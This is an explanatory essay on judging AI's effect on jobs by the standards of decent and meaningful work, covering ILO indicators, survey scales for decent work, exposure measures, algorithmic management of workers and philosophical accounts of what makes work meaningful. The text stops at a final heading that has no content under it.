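# Decent work and meaningful work as criteria for judging how AI changes jobs

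## What it means to ask whether AI makes a job better or worse

Labour researchers judge jobs by whether the work is decent and meaningful, as well as by pay and the number of people employed. Decent work meets the minimum conditions owed to every worker, such as fair income, safety, security, rights and a voice. Meaningful work is worth doing for reasons beyond pay. Both criteria are older than today's AI systems, and researchers now apply them to jobs in which an AI system does part of what a person used to do.

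### The claims handler

An insurance claims handler used to read each file, decide whether the policy covered the loss, and write to the customer with the decision. Her employer then brought in an AI system that reads the file and drafts the decision. She now checks the draft, corrects it if she has to, and signs it. Her pay, hours and job title have stayed the same.

The handler is an invented example, but some employers are arranging work similarly. In Nevada, state employees called referees hear appeals over unemployment benefits and write the rulings. In March 2026 the state was about to hand the drafting to a tool run by Google. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the procedure. The tool goes through the material from the hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign off. Officials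 said the tool could do this in five minutes. The referee's check adds ten to thirty minutes. Without the tool, the process takes from ten minutes to several hours.

An employment survey counts the claims handler as one full-time employee both before and after the change, and her recorded wage stays the same. If she clears more claims in a day, output per hour rises and the company's productivity figures improve. Headcount can still change elsewhere. Customer service agents at the US insurer Allstate use AI to write emails about claims. Its chief executive, Tom Wilson, said that he had not fired 100 people because of it but did need to hire fewer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025). Counting those missing hires would help measure the effect on people outside the company, but not how the agents' own work had changed.

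The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, distinguishes job quantity from job quality. In the ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), its Director-General notes that job quality may change even where employment stays broadly stable, as in the handler's case.

Asking whether AI makes a job better or worse involves two questions, whether the conditions are still acceptable and whether the work is still worth doing. A claims handler who signs decisions drafted by AI may face worse conditions if the company now expects her to sign three times as many, or holds her responsible for an error in a draft that she had four minutes to read. She may find the work more worthwhile because she settles people's claims faster and with fewer mistakes, or less worthwhile because she feels she has become a proofreader. The two questions need separate answers, because a safe,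 secure, well-paid job can consist of signing things, and work with an obvious purpose can still wreck a person's health.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is one activity with a result, such as a damage estimate or a letter. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person is employed to do, together with its terms and relationships. O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, a profile in an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists 29 tasks. They include examining claim forms to determine coverage, assessing damage to property, interviewing witnesses, negotiating settlements and attending mediations. A single claims handler probably does only some of them.

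The drafting system affects only a few of these tasks and adds a new one, checking machine-written drafts. This changes how the handler divides her week, and it may change the character of the job, even though she still does most of the tasks on the list.

The contract, pay, supervisor and colleagues belong to a job as a whole rather than to any single task. Two people who check identical drafts all day have very different jobs if one is a permanent employee and the other is paid per draft. A study that looks only at tasks will miss that difference, even though much of what makes work decent depends on such conditions.

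### Automation, augmentation and algorithmic management

AI changes jobs in three ways. In automation, an AI system does a task with little or no human involvement. In augmentation, it helps a person who remains responsible for the task. In algorithmic management, software assigns workers tasks, or monitors, rates or pays them.

The German insurer Allianz describes a tool of the augmenting kind: it compares a claim with the invoices and the account of the incident, points out discrepancies, suggests next steps and can draft emails for the handler. Where help ends and replacement begins is harder to say, and researchers need a rule for it. The AI company Anthropic sorts conversations between people and its model Claude into five patterns, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, group as automation or augmentation. Anthropic (2026) was still using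 the same five the following March. Applied to a claims handler, they would look like this:

| Pattern | Group | What the handler does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the file and takes the finished letter |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Has the system write the letter and tells it what to fix |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks what an exclusion clause means |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the letter together with the system |
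| Validation | Augmentation | Writes the letter herself and asks for comments |

The handler who checks drafts is doing validation in reverse, since the system writes and she comments. Under Anthropic's patterns, her letters count as automation, yet she signs and answers for every one, which is characteristic of augmentation. Both labels fit if writing and deciding are treated as separate tasks. The system automates the writing, and it augments the deciding provided she has the time and authority to reach a different decision from the one in the draft.

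The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) instructs its coders to count AI help as augmentation only if it reduces the human labour in a substantial part of the task, and to ignore light-touch assistance. If a handler writes her own letters and asks an AI system for comments, which saves her no time, Anthropic would count this as augmentation, but the *Atlas* would probably not count it at all. Figures for "augmentation" from the two sources are therefore not interchangeable.

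Employers' descriptions are a weak guide to how AI has changed a job. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025) reported that all 14,000 Allstate employees who investigate claims used the company's AI writing tool, while people still made the decisions. Allstate's chief information officer later told the *Wall Street Journal* that claims agents look the emails over for accuracy but "they're not writing them anymore". A company spokesperson then told Tangermann, in *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*, that employees are responsible for drafting all customer emails and can choose to use AI to make them clearer. The officer's account implies that Allstate has automated a task, while the spokesperson's implies that staff have an optional aid, and an agent's working day would be quite different in each case.

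The Nevada tool has been given both labels. NASCIO (2025), the association of US states' chief information officers, published a description of it as both automating the laborious parts of case review and empowering referees to concentrate on analysis and interpretation. Both may be true. Judging the referee's job would require knowing who writes the first version, how often referees overrule it, and what happens to them when they do.

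The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. It therefore affects workers by changing how they are managed. An employer survey described in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covered 15 uses of such software. Four are for instructing workers (allocating schedules, for example), seven for monitoring them (working speed, location, the tone of calls) and four for evaluating them (setting targets, rewarding, sanctioning, keeping a leaderboard). The software need not be AI, since a timer and a fixed rule are enough to rank claims handlers by drafts checked per hour.

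The insurer could introduce such a ranking without changing any of the handler's tasks, and her working conditions would still change. A single product could also change both, since a system that gives her drafts to sign can easily log how long she takes to sign them.

### Exposure is not an effect

Much research on AI and work reports exposure rather than automation or augmentation. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up a task or an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The standard rubric comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which human annotators and the language model GPT-4 rated the tasks of US occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with further software, could at least halve the time a person takes to do it at the same quality.

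Nevada's rulings show how the test works. If we count only the referee's time, a thirty-minute check cuts the work by at least half on rulings that used to take an hour or more, but even the shortest check saves no time on a ruling that used to take ten minutes. The condition about quality is harder to apply. Nevada's contract requires state workers to find at least nine in ten of the tool's rulings correct, but it doesn't compare them with the rulings that referees write unaided.

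To get from tasks to an occupation, researchers turn the ratings into numbers and average them. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give a task 0 if AI cannot reach the threshold and 1 if a general-purpose system reaches it alone. A task scores an intermediate value, δ, if the speed-up depends on additional software or access to internal data, or on the system's ability to interpret images. They then weight each task by its share of working time:

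exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of time × task score)

Suppose the handler spends 40% of her time drafting decisions (score 1), 30% reading files in the company's own database (score δ), and 30% inspecting damage and attending mediations (score 0). With δ at the customary value of one half, her exposure is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. It is 0.40 with δ at 0 and 0.70 with δ at 1, though her work is the same in all three cases. Mouchel and colleagues point out that δ is how much credit to give a speed-up that would need software beyond the standalone system, and that this cannot be determined from data.

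A high exposure score is a reason to examine a job, but even a score that everyone accepted would not settle the handler's two questions. Three insurers might have handlers with identical task lists. One never buys a drafting system. Another buys it and lets its handlers use the time they save to talk to claimants by telephone. The third buys it, dismisses half its handlers and doubles the quota for the rest. The handlers' exposure score is the same at all three insurers, and buying the system does not change it. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact and left open whether AI would help workers or displace them. Mouchel and colleagues add that it does not measure adoption or forecast wages.

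### Decency, meaning, quality and satisfaction

Whoever does go and look needs to keep four ideas apart, because the same change can move them in different directions.

*Decent work* is a minimum standard. The handler's job fails to meet it if the job no longer gives her what every worker is owed, and an interesting caseload does not make up for unpaid overtime.

*Meaningful work* is work worth doing apart from the salary. Checking drafts might be meaningful because it uses the worker's judgement, or because a family whose kitchen has burned down gets the right answer. Accounts differ on whether the worker's own feeling that the work is meaningful is enough to make it so.

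*Job quality* is the set of job features known to affect workers' well-being. The ILO includes wages, working time, safety, opportunities to learn, autonomy and the intensity of work. If the system spares the handler some tedious typing but her deadlines get tighter, one feature improves and another gets worse. Job quality is a scale with no fixed minimum below which a job fails.

*Job satisfaction* is how content a worker is with the job overall. She may be more content than before because the days are easier and she likes her colleagues, yet still think the work has lost its point.

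Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, distinguish decent work, which covers conditions that every employee should have, from meaningful work, an ideal that goes beyond material benefits. One reason people confuse the two is that discussions of both include pay and job security. They treat job satisfaction as arising partly from each. If that is right, a drop in the handler's satisfaction is hard to interpret by itself, since either worse conditions or less meaningful work could cause it.

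When researchers ask the handler to judge her own job, they record perceived decency and perceived meaningfulness. She can be mistaken, particularly about decency. For example, if she does not know that the company logs the pace of her work, she cannot count the logging against the job.

### From a concept to a number

Researchers cannot observe decency or meaning directly, so they have to turn each concept into something they can observe, such as a statistic, a questionnaire item or an interview question. They call this operationalisation. Ghosh and colleagues broke decency down into working hours, work-life balance, job security, growth opportunities, pay and working conditions. They asked their interviewees about each, first as it was and then as they imagined it would be with AI. Any such list involves choosing what to leave out. Theirs has no separate heading for having a voice at work,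 although they name social dialogue as one of the four pillars of the ILO's decent work agenda.

A questionnaire item is a single question or statement with a fixed set of answers. When the answers run in order from less to more, they form a rating scale, and researchers can convert them to numbers and average them. In the O*NET OnLine profile of claims adjusters, 57% of respondents answered "A lot of freedom" to the item "Freedom to Make Decisions". On another item, about freedom to determine one's tasks, priorities and goals, the most common answer was "Some freedom", chosen by 50%.

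People doing the job gave those answers in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *Updates*. The answers can describe claims work before an employer such as Allstate introduced AI drafting. Someone would have to ask handlers the same questions again to learn whether the drafting changed anything.

A measure is reliable if repeated or parallel answers agree. If the handler rates her freedom as high on Monday and low on Friday, and nothing has changed in between, the difference is noise. Parallel answers can come from two items on the same concept or from two raters who judge the same thing. The two items about freedom may not be parallel, because a handler can be free to decide each claim as she sees fit and still have no say over which claims reach her. A gap between her answers would then reflect the job rather than a fault in the questionnaire.

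Agreement between raters can also result partly from how a study sets them up. Eloundou and colleagues compared their human annotators' ratings with GPT-4's, but they had tuned GPT-4's instructions to agree with a sample of their own labels.

A reliable item may still not be valid, meaning that it may not capture the concept it is supposed to measure. A count of keystrokes is highly reliable, since two counters will give the same total, but it is a poor measure of how well the handler does her job. A question about job satisfaction is likewise a poor measure of meaning, however steady her answers. Mouchel and colleagues also require validity of exposure scores, which likewise stand for something that nobody can observe. One way to test a score is to compare it with what people do with AI. But people may use another product for a task that rarely shows up in Claude's records. Anthropic's measure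 of use also leaves out any task rated below one half in 2023, so some of the agreement between that measure and the 2023 ratings comes from the way Anthropic constructed the measure.

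## Decent work: the standard, its indicators and its questionnaires

Decent work has been the ILO's primary goal since 1999. Juan Somavía, then its Director-General, proposed the goal in *Decent Work* (1999), his report to the organisation's annual conference. By decent work he meant productive work in conditions of "freedom, equity, security and dignity". The ILO had 39 major programmes, and Somavía used the report to group its work under four objectives, now usually called the pillars of decent work: employment, rights at work, social protection and social dialogue.

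The employment pillar concerns whether there is productive work for people who want it. Rights at work include freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and a safe and healthy workplace. Social protection supports people who are ill, injured, old or out of work. Social dialogue is consultation and negotiation between governments, employers and workers, the three groups that run the ILO.

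In its Declaration on Social Justice for a Fair Globalization, the ILO (2008) called the four objectives equally important and inseparable, and committed all member states to pursuing them. In 2015 the United Nations made decent work for all part of Sustainable Development Goal 8, alongside economic growth and full employment.

Because the pillars of decent work are inseparable, they set a minimum standard, and success on one cannot make up for failure on another. An insurer that paid its claims handlers a bonus for giving up the right to join a union would not be offering them decent work. Doubling their already adequate pay would make the job better, but not more decent in this sense. Some parts of the standard, such as the ban on forced labour, are the same everywhere, while the level of others, such as minimum pay, depends on the country.

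Frameworks for job quality have no such line. The OECD's framework covers earnings, labour market security and the quality of the working environment. *The Quality of Employment and Decent Work* (Burchell, Sehnbruch and colleagues, 2014) describes an index by Green and Mostafa that Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, published in 2012. The index has four parts: earnings, prospects, working time and the intrinsic quality of the job. Each respondent to the 2010 European Working Conditions Survey received a score on each part, so researchers can compare averages for women and men, or for any two countries. Turkish workers had the lowest average for intrinsic quality and Danish workers a high one, while France did worse than expected.

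Green's *Decent Work and The Quality of Work and Employment* treats job quality as a narrower concept than decent work. If an insurer automates its dullest jobs and dismisses the people who did them, the average quality of its jobs rises, but the employment pillar of decent work also covers the people it dismissed.

### Indicators for countries

The ILO held a meeting of experts in September 2008 to decide how to measure decent work. The resulting framework divides the four pillars into ten elements, such as adequate earnings, decent working time and social security. The ILO's *Decent Work Indicators* (2013), a manual for people who produce or use the figures, follows this framework.

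The decent work standard has two kinds of indicator. A statistical indicator is a number, such as the rate of injuries at work or the share of employees working excessive hours. A legal indicator describes what the law provides, such as how much notice an employer must give before dismissing someone. A country can do well on one and badly on the other, since a good law may be widely ignored. Burchell and colleagues count 19 core indicators and 25 additional ones, plus 8 variables that describe a country's economy and society.

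In its slides presenting the manual, the ILO includes questions a worker might ask, such as what happens if she falls ill and how dangerous the work is. It says that traditional labour statistics can be used to answer some of these questions, but that others are harder to answer this way. It also recommends reporting figures separately for women and men wherever possible.

These indicators mostly describe countries. They can show that a country's laws protect people who fall ill, or that its injury rate is falling, but they are of little help in judging whether a particular claims handler has decent work.

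### Whether the concept is too vague to measure

Burchell and colleagues argue that the ILO's definition is "extremely vague and all-encompassing" and that nobody can measure decent work across countries. They base this partly on the ILO's own attempts to measure it. In 2001 its regional office for Latin America and the Caribbean published an index of seven indicators for 15 countries, and added further dimensions the following year. In 2003 the ILO's journal, the *International Labour Review*, published several competing methods. Under one of them, Russia had a smaller shortfall in decent work than the United Kingdom, the United States or Japan, and working conditions in Spain and Italy looked worse than in Tanzania or Nepal.

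Burchell and colleagues blame such results on a lack of comparable data. But governments and employers also disliked being ranked, and work on a single index stalled. The International Organisation of Employers complained in 2008 that decent work set no clear parameters. The ILO turned to profiles of individual countries and had produced about 17 by the time Burchell and colleagues wrote. Each profile used whatever data the country had, so the statistics were not comparable either.

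Better data would not answer all of their objections. They argue that because the ILO announced decent work as a mission statement, it was never clear which parts expressed the ILO's values and which parts researchers were free to revise. The concept also combines conditions of individuals (forced labour), workplaces (safety) and whole countries (social protection law), so researchers cannot simply score each job and compare women with men, or migrants with other workers. Finally, they argue that social dialogue is better understood as a cause of decent work than as part of it.

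*The Decent Work Questionnaire* (Ferraro, Pais and colleagues, 2018) quotes the ILO's 2001 answer to the last point. The ILO said that rights are the preconditions of decent work, employment and social protection are its content, and social dialogue is the process that achieves it. This concedes much of the criticism, because an index that adds all four together mixes causes with results. Still, workers may be owed a say in how an employer changes their jobs, whether or not having a say improves their pay or safety.

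Many experts also replied that a single number would be the wrong goal. Gender specialists told the ILO that one figure per country would hide the gap between men's and women's conditions. That is a good argument for publishing indicators separately, but it does not answer the charge of vagueness.

The ILO may have needed a broad definition to get agreement. *What Is Decent Work?*, a literature review, notes that more radical writers preferred the idea of "dignified work", and that the need to satisfy governments, employers and unions has always limited how far the ILO could go.

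Burchell and colleagues considered the European Union the better example because its surveys gave researchers comparable data on jobs. But three of them, Piasna, Burchell and Sehnbruch, later found in *Job quality in European employment policy* that precise measurement had not led to much policy. They conclude that the EU failed to make significant progress in writing job quality into its own objectives and guidelines.

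The criticism has lasted because decent work is now a global goal. *The Quality of Employment in Latin America* argues that promoting decent work for all without a coherent concept, data and a measure is problematic, especially in middle-income countries. It cites a method that Sehnbruch and colleagues published in 2020 for measuring the quality of employment in nine countries. Measurement is therefore possible if researchers choose a few dimensions and leave out the rest of the agenda.

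A more direct way to address the problem of levels is to ask workers themselves. According to the meta-analysis *The associations of decent work with wellbeing and career capabilities*, Webster and colleagues built a tool with nine ILO indicators to study security guards, farm workers and hospitality workers in South Africa. Psychologists have since written two questionnaires that are more widely used.

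### The Decent Work Scale

Duffy, Allan and colleagues (2017) developed the Decent Work Scale for psychology of working theory, an account of how decent work meets basic human needs. The scale has 15 items in five subscales of three items each. *Linking Decent Work and Well-Being Among Chinese Millennial Employees* gives an example from each subscale:

| Subscale | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Safe working conditions | I feel emotionally safe interacting with people at work |
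| Access to healthcare | I get good healthcare benefits from my job |
| Adequate compensation | I am rewarded adequately for my work |
| Free time and rest | I have free time during the work week |
| Complementary values | The values of my organization match my family values |

Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 15 to 105. Researchers reverse the answers to negative items, such as "I am not properly paid for my work", before calculating the total, so a 2 becomes a 6.

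Duffy and colleagues gave a large pool of items to 275 working adults. They then cut the pool to 15 using exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. When they tested the structure on another 589 people, a bifactor model fitted best, meaning that each answer reflects both a general sense of decency and something specific to the subscale. The structure was the same across gender, income, social class, and majority and minority ethnic groups. Comparisons between groups depend on this, because a difference in scores means little if the groups understand the items differently.

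Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, is close to 1 when people answer the items of a scale consistently. *Developing social and emotional competence in higher vocational education* reports values from 0.77 to 0.87 in the original study. In the Chinese version, they ranged from 0.68 for safety to 0.87 for pay.

In *Decent work in the UK*, researchers gave the scale to 294 people, mostly recruited through social media. Alpha for the whole scale was 0.85. The bifactor model fitted very well, with a comparative fit index of 0.99 (above 0.90 is acceptable) and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.03 (0.08 or less is acceptable). But a model with five related subscales and no general factor fitted almost as well, so the British data do not settle whether decency is a single quality that the total score can measure.

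Together the subscales accounted for 41% of the variation in job satisfaction, 28% in how meaningful people found their work, and 20% in their intention to leave their occupation. These results are weak evidence that the scale measures decency, although researchers count them as evidence of validity. Burchell and colleagues point out that people adapt to poor conditions and come to expect less, which is one reason average job satisfaction can be lower in a rich country than in a poor one. The British researchers also wonder, about their own scale, whether someone in objectively indecent conditions could still feel that the work is decent.

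Once the researchers controlled for the other four subscales, only complementary values predicted satisfaction, meaning and the intention to leave. This subscale is also the hardest to match to the ILO's standard. An employer may have values that a worker's family dislikes and still meet every condition on the ILO's list. If agreement with the employer's values helps make work feel meaningful, the scale correlates with meaning partly because of items that have little to do with a minimum standard.

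Healthcare causes a different problem. Duffy and colleagues developed the scale in the United States, where many people get health insurance through their employer, so the British researchers had to reword the healthcare items. One now states that the respondent's job provides better healthcare benefits than the universal system. Someone who is content with the National Health Service and has no private insurance should answer 1. Doing so on all three items gives her 18 points fewer than someone who answers 7, although she can see a doctor whenever she needs one. *Latent profile analysis on the decent work of Chinese employees* describes a Chinese version whose sample item is about good medical insurance provided by the state. Good public healthcare therefore raises a worker's score in the Chinese version but can lower it in the British one, so it is unsafe to compare totals from the two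 countries.

The British researchers also asked another group what a job needs to be decent, and analysed 97 answers. Pay came up 78 times, time off 52 times, safety 34 times and values 28 times. Healthcare came up twice, both times in connection with sick pay. Twenty-five answers mentioned control over working life, which included autonomy, influence and union representation. Eleven mentioned job security. The scale has no items on control or job security. Most of the respondents were white-collar professionals, so the counts may not hold for warehouse workers or cleaners.

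### The Decent Work Questionnaire

Ferraro and colleagues wrote 72 items based on the ILO's ten elements of decent work, tested them on 636 workers in Portugal and 1,039 in Brazil, and kept 31. The resulting questionnaire gives seven subscale scores and a global score. Ferraro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) confirmed the same structure in a sample of 1,465 highly skilled Italians. All three samples were knowledge workers, so the questionnaire's reliability for people in low-paid manual work needs separate evidence.

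Answers run from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). *Youth, work, and equity*, a study of young workers, reports two differences that a global score would have hidden. The average was 3.58 for health and safety but 2.46, below the midpoint of 3, for social protection. On fundamental principles and values, men averaged 3.87 and women 3.42.

Going by the names of their subscales, the two questionnaires cover the ILO's elements roughly as follows:

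| ILO element | Decent Work Scale | Decent Work Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Employment opportunities | None | Opportunities |
| Adequate earnings and productive work | Adequate compensation | Meaningful remuneration; fulfilling and productive work |
| Decent working time | Free time and rest | Adequate working time and workload |
| Combining work, family and personal life | Free time and rest, in part | Adequate working time and workload, in part |
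| Work that should be abolished | None | No separate subscale |
| Stability and security of work | None | No separate subscale |
| Equal opportunity and treatment | None | Fundamental principles and values |
| Safe work environment | Safe working conditions | Health and safety |
| Social security | Access to healthcare, in part | Social protection |
| Social dialogue and representation | None | No separate subscale |

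The Decent Work Scale omits the social dialogue pillar. It covers safety from the rights pillar, healthcare from the social protection pillar, and the terms of a job from the employment pillar, but not the chance of getting or keeping one. The Decent Work Questionnaire covers much more, but it has no separate score for whether workers have a union or anyone else to represent them. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because a worker can report her pay but may not know whether her industry has a collective agreement, and surveys of workers leave out people without a job.

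Adding up the answers also hides whether a job meets every minimum, because high scores on some items can offset low scores on others. Suppose a worker gives 7 to each of the twelve items on healthcare, pay, free time and values, and 1 to each of the three on safety. Her total on the Decent Work Scale is 87. A colleague who gives 5 to everything gets 75. The first worker has the higher score, yet her job fails the ILO's standard because good pay cannot make up for a dangerous workplace. To judge whether a job is decent, researchers would need a minimum for each subscale, which the usual scoring does not include.

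### A claims handler with a monitoring tool

Suppose the claims handler's employer buys an AI monitoring tool. It times her checks, rates the tone of her phone calls and shows her supervisor a daily score. Her pay and hours stay the same.

The ILO's country indicators would probably not change. One insurer's software cannot change a national injury rate, and even if every insurer bought it, earnings, hours and social security coverage could all stay the same. A legal indicator would record a new law on workplace monitoring, but not the monitoring itself.

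In the OECD's job-quality framework, the change would fall under the working environment, and also under security if low scores lead to dismissals. In Eurofound's, it would fall under the intrinsic quality of the job. Both frameworks depend on surveys with suitable questions, for instance about pace or autonomy, and enough monitored workers in the sample. Eurofound's general overviews have appeared about every five years, so a tool bought just after one survey could be in use for years before the next.

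On the Decent Work Scale, the handler has no reason to change her answers about pay, healthcare and free time. Her answer to the sample safety item may not change either, because it is about her dealings with people, and her colleagues may be as friendly as ever. If she gave every item a 5 before, her total was 75. If she now dreads talking to her supervisor and marks all three safety items two points lower, it falls to 69. A cut in her healthcare benefits could lower the total by the same amount, so a researcher would need the subscale scores to tell what kind of problem she had, and even those would not show that software caused it.

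The Decent Work Questionnaire is more likely to detect the change, because one of its subscales covers workload as well as working time. If the daily score makes her work faster, she can report a heavier workload in the same number of hours. She might also give lower marks for health and safety, or for fundamental principles and values if she thinks the scoring is unfair. None of the seven subscales specifically covers monitoring or the use of workers' data.

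Neither questionnaire would show whether the insurer consulted its staff before buying the tool. This question is central to the ILO's standard, and a researcher could answer it by talking to a union representative or reading meeting minutes.

### How the ILO applies the standard to AI

The ILO Director-General's 2026 report on AI discusses job quality dimension by dimension rather than going through the ten elements. On work intensity, it warns that employers may use the time AI saves to raise output targets, tighten deadlines or cut workers' recovery time. A claims handler who used to get a break from difficult decisions while typing a routine letter may now go straight from one decision to the next.

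AI can increase a professional's *autonomy* by giving her better information for her own decisions, or reduce it by prescribing the steps she must follow. The Director-General expects this to affect white-collar occupations that have traditionally relied on judgement, and how much meaning people find in their work.

*Monitoring* may help an employer coordinate work, but it also gives the employer information that workers lack. The report adds that keystrokes and screen time may not capture the full value of someone's work, so a worker can be watched more closely and still be assessed poorly.

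For *safety*, the benefits include predicting when machinery will fail and detecting hazards early, but the report also lists mental overload and the strain of continuous monitoring as drawbacks. For *learning*, automating routine tasks can free time for harder ones, but beginners often learn from the routine tasks. The report cites early signs of fewer junior positions in information technology and finance.

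Most of these are statements about what AI can or may do. The Director-General calls the evidence on working conditions partial and evolving. He does not say at what point work becomes too intense or a worker has too little autonomy. The report acknowledges that international labour standards, national laws and collective agreements influence many but not all dimensions of job quality. The ten elements include safety but not intensity or autonomy. The handler's employer could therefore take away most of her discretion and still meet the ILO's list, unless the change damaged her health or broke some other rule.

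The report relies heavily on social dialogue as a remedy. It argues that AI systems are more likely to earn trust and work well if workers help develop them, and that products bought off the shelf without consulting workers may fit badly with labour standards. It also cites evidence of significant shortfalls in decent work among the people who label data for AI systems.

### Binding rules for labour platforms

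The ILO has gone further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and online freelancers. On 12 June 2026 its conference adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for such work.

Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a country that ratifies must require platforms to do several things when they use automated systems:

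- Before workers start, the platform must tell them and their representatives that it uses such systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions about it. It must also tell them how far this affects their working conditions or access to work.
- If an automated decision is significant and harms a worker's working arrangements and access to work, the platform must explain it in writing on request.
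- If an automated decision withholds money, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the engagement, the worker can have it reviewed.
- Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews.

Other articles limit the use of workers' personal data to the legitimate purpose for which the platform collected it, and give workers the right to request access to it and to have it corrected or erased. The Convention also prohibits deactivating an account on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

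These rules mostly give workers a right to know about automated management and to challenge some of its results. They set no limit on how closely a platform may watch workers or how fast it may make them work. A more general article requires "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work, which include a safe and healthy workplace. How much protection this article adds will depend on national law.

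A platform might introduce a speed ranking a year after a courier joins. The duty to inform her about automated systems applies before she is engaged, and the article containing that duty has no separate provision for tools introduced later. She might instead rely on her right to timely information about her terms and conditions. She can ask for an explanation and a review if the ranking leads the platform to deactivate her account, but there may be no decision to challenge if it only makes her hurry.

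The Convention covers both employees and self-employed workers but protects them differently. Platform workers who are employees must receive at least the minimum wage where there is one, while governments need only consider extending that protection to the self-employed. Rights to explanation and review may also vary with employment status. After consulting employers and workers, countries can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where substantial special problems arise, but they must give the ILO their reasons.

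The Convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, which means June 2027 at the earliest.

Algorithmic management is also common outside platforms. In an OECD survey of 6,047 managers, cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, 90% of those in the United States and an average of 79% in the European countries covered worked for firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. The claims handler works for an insurer rather than a platform, so the Convention would give her no right to an explanation of her daily score, even if her country ratified it.

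## Meaningful work: what has to be true for work to have meaning

Meaningful work has no agreed standard like the ILO's for decent work. *Work Is Meaningful If There Are Good Reasons to Do It* (Tyssedal, 2023) cites a review that found 36 definitions.

This variety arises partly because researchers ask different questions. According to Michaelson, Pratt and colleagues (2014), organisation scholars study how people come to experience their work as meaningful, while business ethicists and philosophers ask whether meaningful work has features, such as autonomy, that people have a moral right to. An employer who brings in an AI system can change those features without changing how the work feels, so it matters whether work gets its meaning from those features or from how people experience it.

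### Subjective, objective and hybrid accounts

On a *subjective* account, work is meaningful if and only if the worker experiences it as meaningful. Psychologists usually take this view. Blustein, Lysova and Duffy (2023), in *Understanding Decent Work and Meaningful Work*, use Rosso, Dekas and Wrzesniewski's 2010 definition of meaningful work as "work experienced as particularly significant and holding more positive meaning ...". The subjective account easily explains why the same job can mean a lot to one person and nothing to another. Althorpe, in *What is Meaningful Work?*, gives the example of tax accountancy, which may be meaningful to a tax accountant but probably not to a professional surfer.

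On an *objective* account, work is meaningful if it has certain features, whatever the worker feels about it. Philosophers disagree about which features these are, but many choose autonomy. Tyssedal summarises two such accounts. For Schwartz (1982), autonomous people form a plan for their lives and act on it, whereas routine work gives them almost no chance to set aims or choose means. Roessler (2012) holds that people should choose their work freely, influence how it is done and organised, and use their abilities in complex and interesting ways. The Philosophers' Magazine's *What Makes Work Meaningful* emphasises skill, on the Aristotelian ground that people flourish partly by developing their capabilities. (Aristotle himself thought that a good life required freedom from labour.)

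Tyssedal rejects all of these accounts and proposes that work is meaningful to the extent that there are good reasons to do it. His main example is an assembly line in a weapons factory. In peacetime the work is dull and typically meaningless. If war breaks out against an enemy like Hitler, the same dull work becomes meaningful because there are now strong reasons to do it. The war would make no difference on an autonomy account, since the workers have no more discretion than before.

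On a *hybrid* account, the worker must care about the work, and the work must be worth caring about. The idea comes from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who wrote in a 2010 book on meaning in life that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Veltman (2016) and Yeoman (2014) apply it to work. Althorpe's own hybrid account requires that the worker find the work meaningful, that the work be complex enough to need skill and discretion, and that it involve her in questions about whom it helps and how.

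Mortimer, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, bases meaning on a worker's commitment rather than on her feelings. He imagines a worker choosing between a disability rights group and a charity that supplies mosquito nets. Both jobs are stimulating and give her plenty of control, and neither is morally better. She commits herself to disability rights and takes that job, which is now meaningful for her in a way the other would not have been. On this view, work can stay meaningful through a bad year in which it does not feel meaningful, as long as the worker keeps up her commitment.

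### Satisfaction, engagement and calling

A worker in a wartime weapons factory could be thoroughly dissatisfied with her job because of the hours, the noise and the foreman, even though the work is meaningful. Tyssedal suggests that meaning may be the only good thing about such work.

Engagement is the energy and absorption people bring to their tasks. Someone can be absorbed in work that nobody needs, such as a difficult spreadsheet that no one will use.

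A sense of calling is the belief that one is meant to do a particular kind of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* traces one version to Christian thought, in which people glorify God or carry out his will through their work. People who feel called to a job will usually find it meaningful, but they may be mistaken, however strongly they feel called. In Tyssedal's example, a Catholic priest considers his work deeply meaningful and an atheist disagrees, but the two may agree that the work is meaningless if there is no God.

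These distinctions are easier to draw on an objective account of meaningful work. On a subjective account, meaning is a state of mind, like satisfaction, engagement and a sense of calling, so researchers have to show that people can tell these states apart.

Tyssedal also distinguishes the meaning *of* work from meaning *at* work. Suppose one laboratory technician helps to develop a vaccine, while another does less worthwhile research but has close friends in the laboratory. Both have something meaningful in their working lives, but only the first technician's work is itself meaningful. Similarly, an AI drafting system might leave a claims handler's friendships at work intact but remove whatever made writing her letters worthwhile.

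### A contented worker in a pointless job

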